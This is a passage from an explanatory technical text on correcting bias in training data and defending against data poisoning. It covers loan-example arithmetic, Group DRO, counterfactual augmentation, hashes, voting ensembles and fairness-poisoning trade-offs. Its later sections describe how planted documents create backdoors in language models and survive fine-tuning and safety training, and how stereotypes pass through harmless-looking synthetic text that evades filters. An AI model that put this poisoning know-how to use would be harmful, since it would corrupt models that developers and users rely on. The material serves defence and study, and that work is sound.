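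Reweighting can fail when both biases are present, because they can cancel out in the overall repayment rate. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, applied to 400 borrowers, the 100 who would repay all have strong files and the 300 who would not all have weak ones. Branches lose two-thirds of the defaults and mislabel half of the repaid loans as defaults. The records then show 50 repaid loans and 150 defaults, so the repayment rate is still 25%, and reweighting to match group A's 25% changes nothing. But the strong files now contain 50 repaid loans and 50 recorded defaults, and with slightly more mislabelling the learner would refuse everyone.

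### Demographic parity under each bias

Blum and Stangl leave demographic parity out of their table because they consider it inadequate for both selection bias and label bias. They are right about selection bias. In the loan example, the right rule accepts only 41% of B's surviving records, so a learner that must accept 50% also accepts 24 of the 164 surviving weak files, chosen at random. The resulting rule would accept 57% of B's real applicants and 50% of A's.

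Under label bias alone, however, demographic parity recovers the right rule. Wrong labels don't change who is in the data, so the right rule still accepts half of each group, and it makes fewer errors on the recorded labels than any other rule that does so. Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule accepts equal shares of each group, so in their setting it satisfies demographic parity.

Favier and colleagues reached the same conclusion in general terms, and used it to explain simulations that Michael Wick and colleagues published in 2019. Models that equalised acceptance rates did well when Wick's team added label bias, but overshot when it added selection bias. One model avoided the problem by measuring acceptance rates on a separate, unbiased sample without labels. A lender could do the same with its full list of applicants, since measuring acceptance rates doesn't require knowing who repaid.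 Among all 400 applicants in B, the right rule accepts the correct 50%.

Blum and Stangl also disagree with Favier and colleagues about reweighting, which Favier and colleagues regard as a repair for selection bias only. Both teams can be right, because Blum and Stangl ask only whether the yes-or-no decisions are correct. With Kamiran and Calders' weights, the decisions in the label-biased version are right, but equally strong files score 67% in group A and 61% in group B. A lender that used these scores to set interest rates would still overcharge group B. In the version with missing files, the weighted scores are equal.

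Even in simulations, theory only partly predicts how well a correction will work. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, reweighting did worse than expected under selection bias. They suspect this is because random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights.

### When the groups really differ

All these repairs assume that the groups would look alike in sound data. In the version of the loan example where employers had shut group B out of steady jobs, the records are correct and only 40% of B repay, compared with 50% of A. Training under equal opportunity would lead the lender to accept all of B's strong files and a random 140 of its 300 weak ones. This would raise B's true positive rate to 70% but lower accuracy in B from 70% to 56%. Reweighting would change no decisions, because defaults would still outnumber repaid loans among B's weak files after weighting. The lender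 would still accept 25% of B and 50% of A.

A lender that can't tell whether its records are correct can still compare how much accuracy it would lose by wrongly correcting them or wrongly trusting them. In the audited table, 49% of B's strong files and 21% of its weak files show a repaid loan. If those records are correct, a constraint that makes the lender approve strong files anyway lowers accuracy in B by one percentage point, from 65% to 64%. If the branches mislabelled repaid loans, trusting the records lowers it by 20 points, from 70% to 50%. The constraint is therefore the safer choice there, but not where employers had excluded B, because it would then lower accuracy by 14 points.

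*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method where the developer states how the bias arose and how likely it was, and training accounts for this. In tests on synthetic data, standard corrections usually closed the gap between groups but predicted the unbiased outcomes less well. When the groups truly differed, the new method removed only the part of the gap that came from wrong labels. It needs an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, which the developer would have to get from outside the dataset.

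Historical bias is harder to correct by technical means than the other biases because the records are correct, so there is no error to undo. The impossibility results also mean that when base rates differ, no correction can satisfy every fairness measure unless prediction is perfect. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness make some subgroups much worse off.

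### Tests on real data

Corrections are less reliable outside such simple models. *FairSelect* (2026) tested corrections on synthetic and clinical data and found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness. Many of the others had no effect, and some widened the gaps between subgroups. Combining corrections at several stages sometimes helped.

Label bias is especially hard to correct. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) added two levels of it to a collection of face photographs. At the higher level, ordinary training produced a gap of 0.29 between groups in the paper's measure of error rates, and four existing corrections produced gaps between 0.29 and 0.30. At the lower level, ordinary training produced a smaller gap than any of the four corrections.

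Parikh and colleagues had a similar result with models that outline objects in pictures. They shrank the outlines in photographs of women, left those of men alone, and measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the true ones on a scale from 0 to 100. When they had altered half of the women's pictures, ordinary training left a gap of 5.5 points between men and women. Penalties for violating demographic parity, equalized odds or both left gaps of 5.6 to 5.8. These penalties compare overall rates, so they contain no information about where the edge of a face is. On skin images, however, the same penalties reduced the gap from 19.6 points to between 13.1 and 13.9.

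Parikh and colleagues' own method worked much better. Their model learns a separate outlining style for each group, then draws everyone's outlines in the style of the group with the better labels. The gap fell to 0.5 points on the faces and 6.7 on the skin images. In the hardest case, where they had altered all the women's pictures, it fell from 21.0 to 8.9. The method depends on someone knowing which group has the better labels. When the model instead used the style of whichever group was easier to fit, the gap in the hardest case fell only to 16.1.

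A developer without a trustworthy group might use a large pretrained model to help judge which records have sound labels, and train only on those, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) do in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*. Since the pretrained model may be prejudiced too, they adjust its judgements by comparing them across groups.

Developers can also test a correction before relying on it. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes software that adds a known bias to synthetic data, applies a correction, and compares the result with the true labels, much as we damaged and repaired the loan table. Such a test can show that a correction doesn't suit a particular bias, but it can't identify which bias is in the developer's real data.

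### Training for the worst-off group

When a model relies on an accidental cue, the people or things that lack the cue bear most of the errors. Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the model do as well as possible on whichever group it currently serves worst:

choose the model that minimises the largest of the groups' average errors

The algorithm gives every group a weight. After each small batch of records, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × the group's error), rescales the weights, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. A group that the model keeps getting wrong therefore counts for more and more.

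The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. A model can do well on average by using the background. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that the training set contains 184 land birds in front of water and 56 water birds in front of land, together about 5% of the pictures.

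A simpler remedy is to rebalance the groups so that each appears equally often in training. The next table gives accuracy on four common tests for the group where the model is least accurate. The results for rebalancing and Group DRO come from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), and those for ordinary training come from *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025). Because the experiments were separate, the comparison with ordinary training is approximate.

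| Test and misleading cue | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type, background | 69.1% | 87.6% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair, gender | 57.6% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: whether sentences agree, negation | 66.4% | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, mention of a group | 63.2% | 72.0% | 70.0% |

Rebalancing achieves most of the gain on three of the tests and beats Group DRO on comments, so it is sensible to try first. Developers can rebalance by discarding pictures from the large groups, repeating pictures from the small ones, or changing the weights. Discarding pictures until each of the four Waterbirds groups had 56 would leave only 224 to train on. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found that the choice of method strongly affected accuracy for the worst-served group but hardly changed average accuracy,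 so a developer who looked only at the average would not notice the difference.

These methods succeed on Waterbirds because each picture also shows the bird. There is no comparable evidence in the loan example where strong files signal heavy debt in group B. If the file is the model's only input, training for the worst-off group would make the model choose at random between approving strong files and approving weak ones, which is right half the time in each group. That would help B but make the model useless for A, whereas restoring the group column would help B without hurting A.

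Both methods also need to know which records belong to which group. JTT doesn't need this information in training. It trains an ordinary model, then trains a second model with more weight on the records the first got wrong. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds. But the first model will often get mislabeled records wrong, so JTT may train the second model to copy the labeling errors. A correction that protects a group may also not protect new members of that group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' smaller groups, most of the methods it compared became noticeably less accurate on the worst-served group.

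### Changing what a language model reads

Developers of language models can apply similar corrections to text, but text has no column that records each example's group, and it rarely has one right answer. They commonly add counterfactual examples, which are copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) credits this technique to Ran Zmigrod and colleagues in 2019. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of "the guy programmed at his computer", which becomes a sentence about a woman at her computer. For that study, researchers collected news sentences that mentioned one of 60 occupations and a man or a woman, added the swapped copies, and continued pretraining on both.

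If a corpus contains 90 sentences about female nurses and 10 about male ones, adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence produces 100 of each. This removes the imbalance for the words on the swap list, at least in the added text. It doesn't remove other clues to a person's sex, such as hobbies, and a whole dialect has no simple list of swaps. The new text is also a less accurate record of who works as a nurse, which matters if someone asks the model about the workforce. Swapping words without regard to context can also create sentences about men giving birth. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses context to try to reduce the harm to the model's general command of language.

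Developers can also filter the text. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) removed negative sentences about social groups from web text until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. The chance of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its earlier level, while positive associations stayed the same or rose slightly. These results are for the text, not for a model trained on it. The filter also cut the association between "white" and "supremacist" to 19% of its earlier level, so a model might learn less prejudice but also less about white supremacy.

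For most work on data mixing, the effect on bias is unknown. Developers set how heavily sources such as web pages, books and code count in pretraining, usually to make the model more capable. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which presents a method for this, acknowledges that changing the weights may change how strongly a model picks up biases, but does not measure the effect. Reweighting also can't supply text that the sources lack, such as natural conversation in a dialect.

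### Whether fine-tuning removes a bias or hides it

Fine-tuning acts on a model's answers, so it can teach the model to avoid obvious prejudice without changing much else. Hofmann and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3.5, where open prejudice about race decreased but prejudice about dialect remained. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked two small Llama 3.2 models through fine-tuning. The models' agreement with openly stated stereotypes declined, almost to zero in the larger one, while stereotyping in indirect tests stayed about the same.

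*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that indirect bias can even increase after fine-tuning. When asked directly whether "black" was related to negative things such as weapons, Llama 3 70B agreed 49.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 8.1% after. When asked to match "black" and "white" with pairs of words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it gave "black" the negative word 64.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.4% after. A model without a preference would do so half the time.

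Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours, so nothing triggers its training about race. When they took a smaller version of the model and replaced its internal representation of the two words with one from a sentence about race, the indirect bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model reads the words as colours, the 91.4% may partly measure the ordinary symbolism of black and white. The result was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt specified that the words were colours. With first names such as DeShawn and Jake, it was 38.5%, a slight preference in the other direction. The experiment is better evidence that the training depends on recognising a topic than that the training made the model more racist.

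Refusals can also make a model look less biased than its answers are. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026). The models refused 13.6% of prompts that asked them to pick a race for a negative description, but only 3.4% of those with a positive description. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotype. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes when a test is obvious and repeat them when it isn't, but their figures fit this poorly. On direct questions about which of two groups should get authority or resources, 98% of the answers followed the stereotype, compared with 82% on the less obvious task of completing sentences. Many of the tests also forced a choice between groups, which probably exaggerates how biased the models are in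 ordinary use.

Instructions not to discriminate are weaker still. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions in hiring tasks. They worked in simple tests, but gaps in interview rates reappeared once the prompt included realistic details about the company. Changing the model's internal activity worked better. Karvonen and Marks averaged this activity over texts about each of two groups, took the difference as a direction u, and moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

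new activity = old activity + (midpoint − position along u) × u

If texts about Black people averaged 2 along this direction and texts about white people averaged 6, the model would process every applicant as a 4. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than half a point for some models and by up to 3.7 points for others.

This edit is closer to removing a bias than a refusal or an instruction is, because the model can no longer use that signal in its decision. But it covers only the attributes someone thought to look for, and the bias remains if anyone runs the stored model without the edit. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making a model more aware of race, while Karvonen and Marks did so by making models less aware of it. The approaches differ because a hiring model needs to ignore race, whereas a model sorting loaded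 words has to notice that race might be involved.

### Matching the correction to the bias

Every correction in the table below needs information from outside the biased dataset. In the health cost example, the best repair was to change the label from cost to illness, which required separate records of illness. The last column lists the information needed in each case.

| Bias | Correction that fits | Correction that does not fit | Outside knowledge needed |
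|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | A deliberate choice of goal, carried out with separate thresholds or limits on how people use the score | Reweighting or a fairness constraint applied as if the records were wrong | Which differences between groups a decision may reflect, and who bears the cost of ignoring them |
| Selection bias | Recovery of the missing records, reweighting, or training under equal opportunity | Demographic parity measured on the surviving records | Who is missing, and how the chance of staying in the data depends on the outcome |
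| Label bias | A better label, or training under equal opportunity; demographic parity also works if the best rule accepts equal shares | Equalized odds measured on the recorded labels, or more data with the same labels | A sample of true outcomes, or a group whose labels are sound |
| Accidental cues | Rebalancing, or training for the worst-off group | More data from the same source | What the cue is, and which records lack it |
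| Feedback loops | Weights that offset how often the model sends someone to look, plus some decisions made at random | Retraining on records that the model's own decisions produced | How each decision affected what people recorded |

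## Defences against poisoned data, and their conflict with fairness

Corrections for accidental bias assume that errors arose in a particular way, which may not hold when an attacker plants them. In the loan example, an attacker who records 41 repaid loans as defaults makes the learner refuse everyone in group B. Kamiran and Calders' weights happen to undo this attack, because the changed labels lower B's recorded repayment rate to 40%. A repaid loan in B then counts as 1.19 and a default as 0.87, so B's strong files count as 118 repaid loans against 88 defaults. But the weights depend only on the group's overall rate, so they would correct nothing if the changes left that rate at 50%.

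Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that the guarantees of earlier corrections, including those of Jiang and Nachum and of Blum and Stangl, don't hold when someone picks records to do damage. Those corrections assume that errors fall evenly across some part of the population. Defences against poisoning usually assume only a limit on how much the attacker can change. They can act before, during or after training, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

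### Controlling where data comes from

The makers of large image collections often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. A picture can change after the makers check it and before a user downloads it, for example because its domain name has expired and somebody else has registered it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such collections in 2022. The share of pictures that had been hosted on now-expired domains ranged from 0.29% in a collection from 2022 to 6.48% in one from 2010. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this weakness to poison the data.

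Their remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code. The makers publish the hash of each original picture, and users discard any download that doesn't match. At first only two of the ten collections had hashes, and most download scripts ignored them. After the researchers contacted the makers, six more collections added hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Three large collections released in 2023 still came without hashes.

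A hash check rejects any file that has changed, even harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, so a user who checked hashes would have discarded mostly harmless files. Hashes also can't show whether the original data was correct. In the loan example, they would expose 41 labels that someone altered at head office, but not 41 that a dishonest branch entered wrongly in the first place.

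Wikipedia needs a different defence because its text is supposed to change. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve an edit that was soon undone. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release, which would remove about 90% of malicious edits. The delay would help least in languages with few moderators, and the researchers estimated that most of the non-English editions they studied were already more exposed than the English one.

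Neither method works for Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted original to compare it with. Graf and colleagues proposed but did not test three measures that use a page's source and history. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls to flag newly added comments. Dropping comments might also remove some of the informal writing in which dialects appear.

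Anthropic argues that poisoning "somewhat" favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the planted text before the developer inspects the data and the model. This only helps a developer who inspects them and can recognise the poison.

### Removing suspicious records

Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents, should protect against someone planting the same page thousands of times. It made no difference to the planted comments that Graf and colleagues followed, probably because each one sat on a different page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting destroyed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but it preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's, because a good paraphrase keeps a claim whether or not it is true.

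A filter can be useful without catching every poisoned document. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. A filter that removed 60% of the 250, leaving 100, would probably have prevented the backdoor, although it would have to remove a larger share if an attacker planted more.

Outlier removal deletes records that look unlike the others, such as loans whose outcome is unusual for that type of file. It works best against planted records with extreme values. No test that examines one record at a time can distinguish the 41 records with changed labels from the 60 genuine defaults among B's strong files, because each altered record looks exactly like a genuine default.

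Looking at a whole dataset can reveal more. Cho and colleagues, who used subliminal learning to pass on stereotypes through harmless-looking text, found that keyword filters and language models acting as judges passed the individual examples. They then tried a statistical screen. If the model that wrote the text had instructions to treat a stereotype as true, the text should become more probable when a model reads that stereotype first. The screen compares this rise with the rise after 20 neutral sentences of the same form, including one about volcanoes:

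z = (average rise after the stereotype − average rise after the neutral sentences) / standard deviation among the neutral sentences

It flags the dataset if z is above 3. If the neutral sentences raise the measure by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the stereotype has to raise it by more than 0.5.

The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with a religious stereotype but only one of six with a gender stereotype, mostly because weaker biases left weaker traces. The developer must also guess which stereotype to test for, and the screen gave false alarms when the scoring model came from a different family than the model that wrote the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

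### A vote among many models

Voting among models limits the damage from poisoned data without identifying any planted records. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed calculation on each record's contents decides which part it joins, so adding one record can't move the others.

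Suppose the winning answer gets V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. A planted record enters only one part and so affects only one model. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After k planted records,

lead ≥ V₁ − V₂ − 2k

The answer therefore cannot change if V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1. Removing a record also affects one model, but altering a record can affect two, because the new version may join a different part from the old one.

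In the loan example, the lender could divide the 1,600 records among 25 models, with 64 records each. Each model would learn from about eight people in group B with strong files, and in about one model in eight, the majority of those records would by chance point to the wrong decision. The vote on lending to such a person would therefore be about 22 to 3. Nine planted records could at worst reduce it to 13 to 12, but a tenth might reverse the decision.

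This guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs the records, and the lender doesn't need to start with clean data. If up to nine records are already planted, the vote of 22 to 3 shows that the decision would have been the same without them. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

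The number of altered records a vote tolerates depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that is much harder to classify, the guarantee held against only nine. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images and take only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the number tolerated to more than 300 changed labels.

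Later work improved the method, but there may be little left to gain. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its unproven conjecture is true and the voting models learn from as little data as any method could.

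Language models are harder to protect because each word affects the next. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had multiple models vote on every token. In their largest test, they divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to teach them to pick the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change which tool the copies chose by vote. The copies together picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

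On a single graphics processor, however, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary conversation, where many different wordings are acceptable. With 20 models and the basic vote, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only that about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same if an attacker changed one training example, and less than one token on average if the attacker changed nine. Voting did better against a real attack than these figures suggest. The attack altered 10% of the training data to make a model mention subjects such as Tesla or immigration in its answers. It succeeded up to 49% of the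 time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

Voting is impractical for pretraining a large model. To withstand 250 planted documents, the vote needs a lead of 501, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Divided among 501 models, that is about 520 million tokens each, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters. The developer would have to accept 501 very weak models or find 501 times as much text, and then run every model for each word of an answer. Voting only during fine-tuning avoids this problem, but the copies share one pretrained model, so all of them would contain any backdoor planted in pretraining.

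### Clean training afterwards, and unlearning

A developer who suspects that a model is poisoned can train it further on trusted data. Graf and colleagues planted comments that slanted models towards a company, and this training worked well against the slant. When the comments had no labels marking questions and answers, the two largest models had no measurable slant after the training.

Backdoors can be more persistent, because clean text rarely contains the trigger. Graf and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which planted behaviour survived both fine-tuning and safety training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes one case in which continued training on clean data worked quite well, but concludes that such retraining is "not universally protective". A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't easily tell whether the retraining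 has worked.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a finished model. The reliable method is to delete the records and retrain from the beginning, which takes a moment in the loan example but can take months for a large language model. With voting, only the model that learned from a deleted record needs retraining. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the existing model. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these in 2024 on image classifiers and language models, and none reliably removed the effects of poisoning, even with a large amount of computation. Both approaches require the developer to know which records to remove.

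### Small groups look suspicious

A defence that treats unusual records as suspect can harm people who are unusual for innocent reasons. In the version of the loan example where strong files in group B signal heavy debt, 30% of people in B with strong files repay, as do 70% of those with weak files. A cleaning program that ignores group predicts that people with strong files will repay and people with weak files will default, because that is the majority pattern overall. If it deletes every exception, it removes 360 of the 1,200 records in A (30%) and 280 of the 400 in B (70%). The 120 records left in B all follow A's pattern, so the cleaned data no longer show that B needs a different rule.

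Real programs delete far fewer records, and cleaning doesn't always harm small groups. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) cites two cleaning methods that improved fairness. The effect on a small group presumably depends on whether its unusual records are mostly errors or mostly accurate. A developer can check by comparing how much the program deletes from each group, which requires knowing each person's group.

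Voting also protects small groups less. In the original loan example, each of the 25 models learns from about 24 people in A with strong files, three times as many as in B, so 24 or 25 models vote to lend to people in A with strong files. It would take more than 11 or 12 planted records to change that decision, but only more than nine to change the same decision in B.

### How a fairness constraint can amplify an attack

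Fairness constraints have the opposite problem, because they prevent the learner from dismissing a small group's records as noise. Suppose an attacker controls a share α of the data and a group makes up a share r. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, prove that the attacker can change the share of the group that a given rule appears to accept by at most

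α / [(1 − α)r + α]

If α is 1%, this is 1.3 percentage points for group A and 3.9 points for group B in the loan example, and 50 points for a group that makes up 1% of the data. A learner required to equalise acceptance rates must respond to this false gap, possibly by changing decisions for everybody else.

Chang and colleagues measured the effect on COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants. They first removed hard-to-predict cases, then trained models to satisfy equalized odds within a chosen tolerance. In the attack shown here, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, up to a tenth of the size of the clean data, and couldn't alter or mislabel them. The fairness gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates between Black and white defendants, measured on clean test data.

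| Gap allowed in training | Gap on test data without an attack | Gap on test data after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The constraints worked when there was no attack. Under attack, the models with the strictest constraints became the most unfair, although they still met their constraints on the poisoned training data. They also lost more accuracy than unconstrained models. When the added records amounted to a fifth of the clean data, these models were little more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

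The added records came mostly from the smallest combination of race and outcome. Unconstrained models effectively ignored these records, getting almost all of them wrong. Strictly constrained models had to fit some of them and became worse at predicting everyone else, especially the white majority. The experiment is good evidence that the conflict exists, but it doesn't show how vulnerable a well-guarded system would be, because the attacker knew the training data and contributed a large part of it.

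### What an attacker can always do

Konstantinov and Lampert asked whether a better learning method could avoid the problem. In their model, an attacker who knows everything about the data and the method can replace a randomly chosen share α of the records with anything. They proved that, on some problems, the attacker can make any learner choose an overly unfair rule, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable unfairness is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the data, so it doubles if that share falls from 20% to 10%. The attacker can also leave accuracy at its best possible level, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

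More data doesn't help because the amount of poisoned data grows with it, and a poisoned table can still look exactly like a clean one from a different population.

Blum and colleagues found that less accuracy is lost if the learner can make some decisions at random. In the loan example, suppose the lender requires exactly equal true positive rates, and an attacker relabels one repaid loan among B's strong files as a default. The right rule now appears to accept 69.8% of good borrowers in B (139 of 199) and 70% in A. If the lender must treat everyone with the same group and file alike, only lending to everybody or to nobody still gives equal rates, and either policy is right half the time. A lender that can decide at random could keep the right rule and also accept about one in 200 of B's weak files, which loses almost no accuracy.

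In practice, a small tolerance would prevent one label from causing such a collapse, but randomness also helps against larger attacks. The next table gives the worst-case loss of accuracy when the learner can use randomness.

| Requirement | Loss of accuracy | Effect of cutting the attacker's share to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | At most proportional to α | The limit falls to a quarter |
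| Calibration | At most proportional to α | The limit falls to a quarter |
| Equal opportunity | At most proportional to the square root of α | The limit falls to half |
| Equalized odds | Can be large however small α is | The loss need not fall |

Even without a fairness requirement, every learner's worst-case loss is at least proportional to α. Demographic parity therefore adds little to the worst-case loss, but equalized odds, the requirement Chang and colleagues studied, remains fragile.

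The two sets of results differ mainly in what the learner may do and what counts as damage. Konstantinov and Lampert require the learner to choose from a fixed set of rules, and the attacker can exploit gaps in that set. Blum and colleagues let it mix random decisions into any rule and use a separate rule for each group. They also assume that at least one of the original rules is fair and that each group has a reasonable share of good outcomes, and they ignore errors from small samples. Most importantly, their limit on lost accuracy applies to a rule that only has to look fair on the poisoned data. The rule may still be unfair to the real population, so their results don't remove Konstantinov and Lampert's concern. Lending at random may also be hard to justify to an applicant who was refused while someone with an identical file was accepted.

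Fairness constraints are still worth keeping where the data is well protected, since they reduced the gap from 0.21 to about 0.06 when nobody attacked. A looser constraint is a sensible compromise if outsiders can contribute records. The most useful precaution is a test set that outsiders can't alter, with enough people from each small group. Such a test set would have revealed the unfairness of Chang and colleagues' constrained models, which passed the fairness check on poisoned data but failed it on clean data. European lenders will eventually have to address both bias and poisoning under Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act.

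### Matching the defence to the poison

| Kind of poisoning | Defence that addresses it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Files or pages changed after collection | Published hashes, or a delay before releasing a snapshot | Anything planted before the makers recorded the hash, and web archives with no trusted original |
| General failure of the model | Outlier removal, and tests on trusted data | Planted records that look ordinary, and small groups whose genuine records look unusual |
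| A change in a few chosen cases | A vote among separately trained models | Cases where the vote is close, and the pretraining of large models |
| Harm to one subgroup | Trusted test records for each group, and a vote | Groups that nobody thought to test, and groups with few records |
| Backdoors | Control of sources, a vote during fine-tuning, and sometimes clean training afterwards | Backdoors already in the pretrained model, and triggers nobody knows about |
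| A slanted opinion | Separate filtering of comments, and clean fine-tuning | Subjects on which there is little other text |
| Traits hidden in synthetic data | A record of which model wrote the data, and statistical screening | Biases that nobody thought to screen for, and data of unknown origin |
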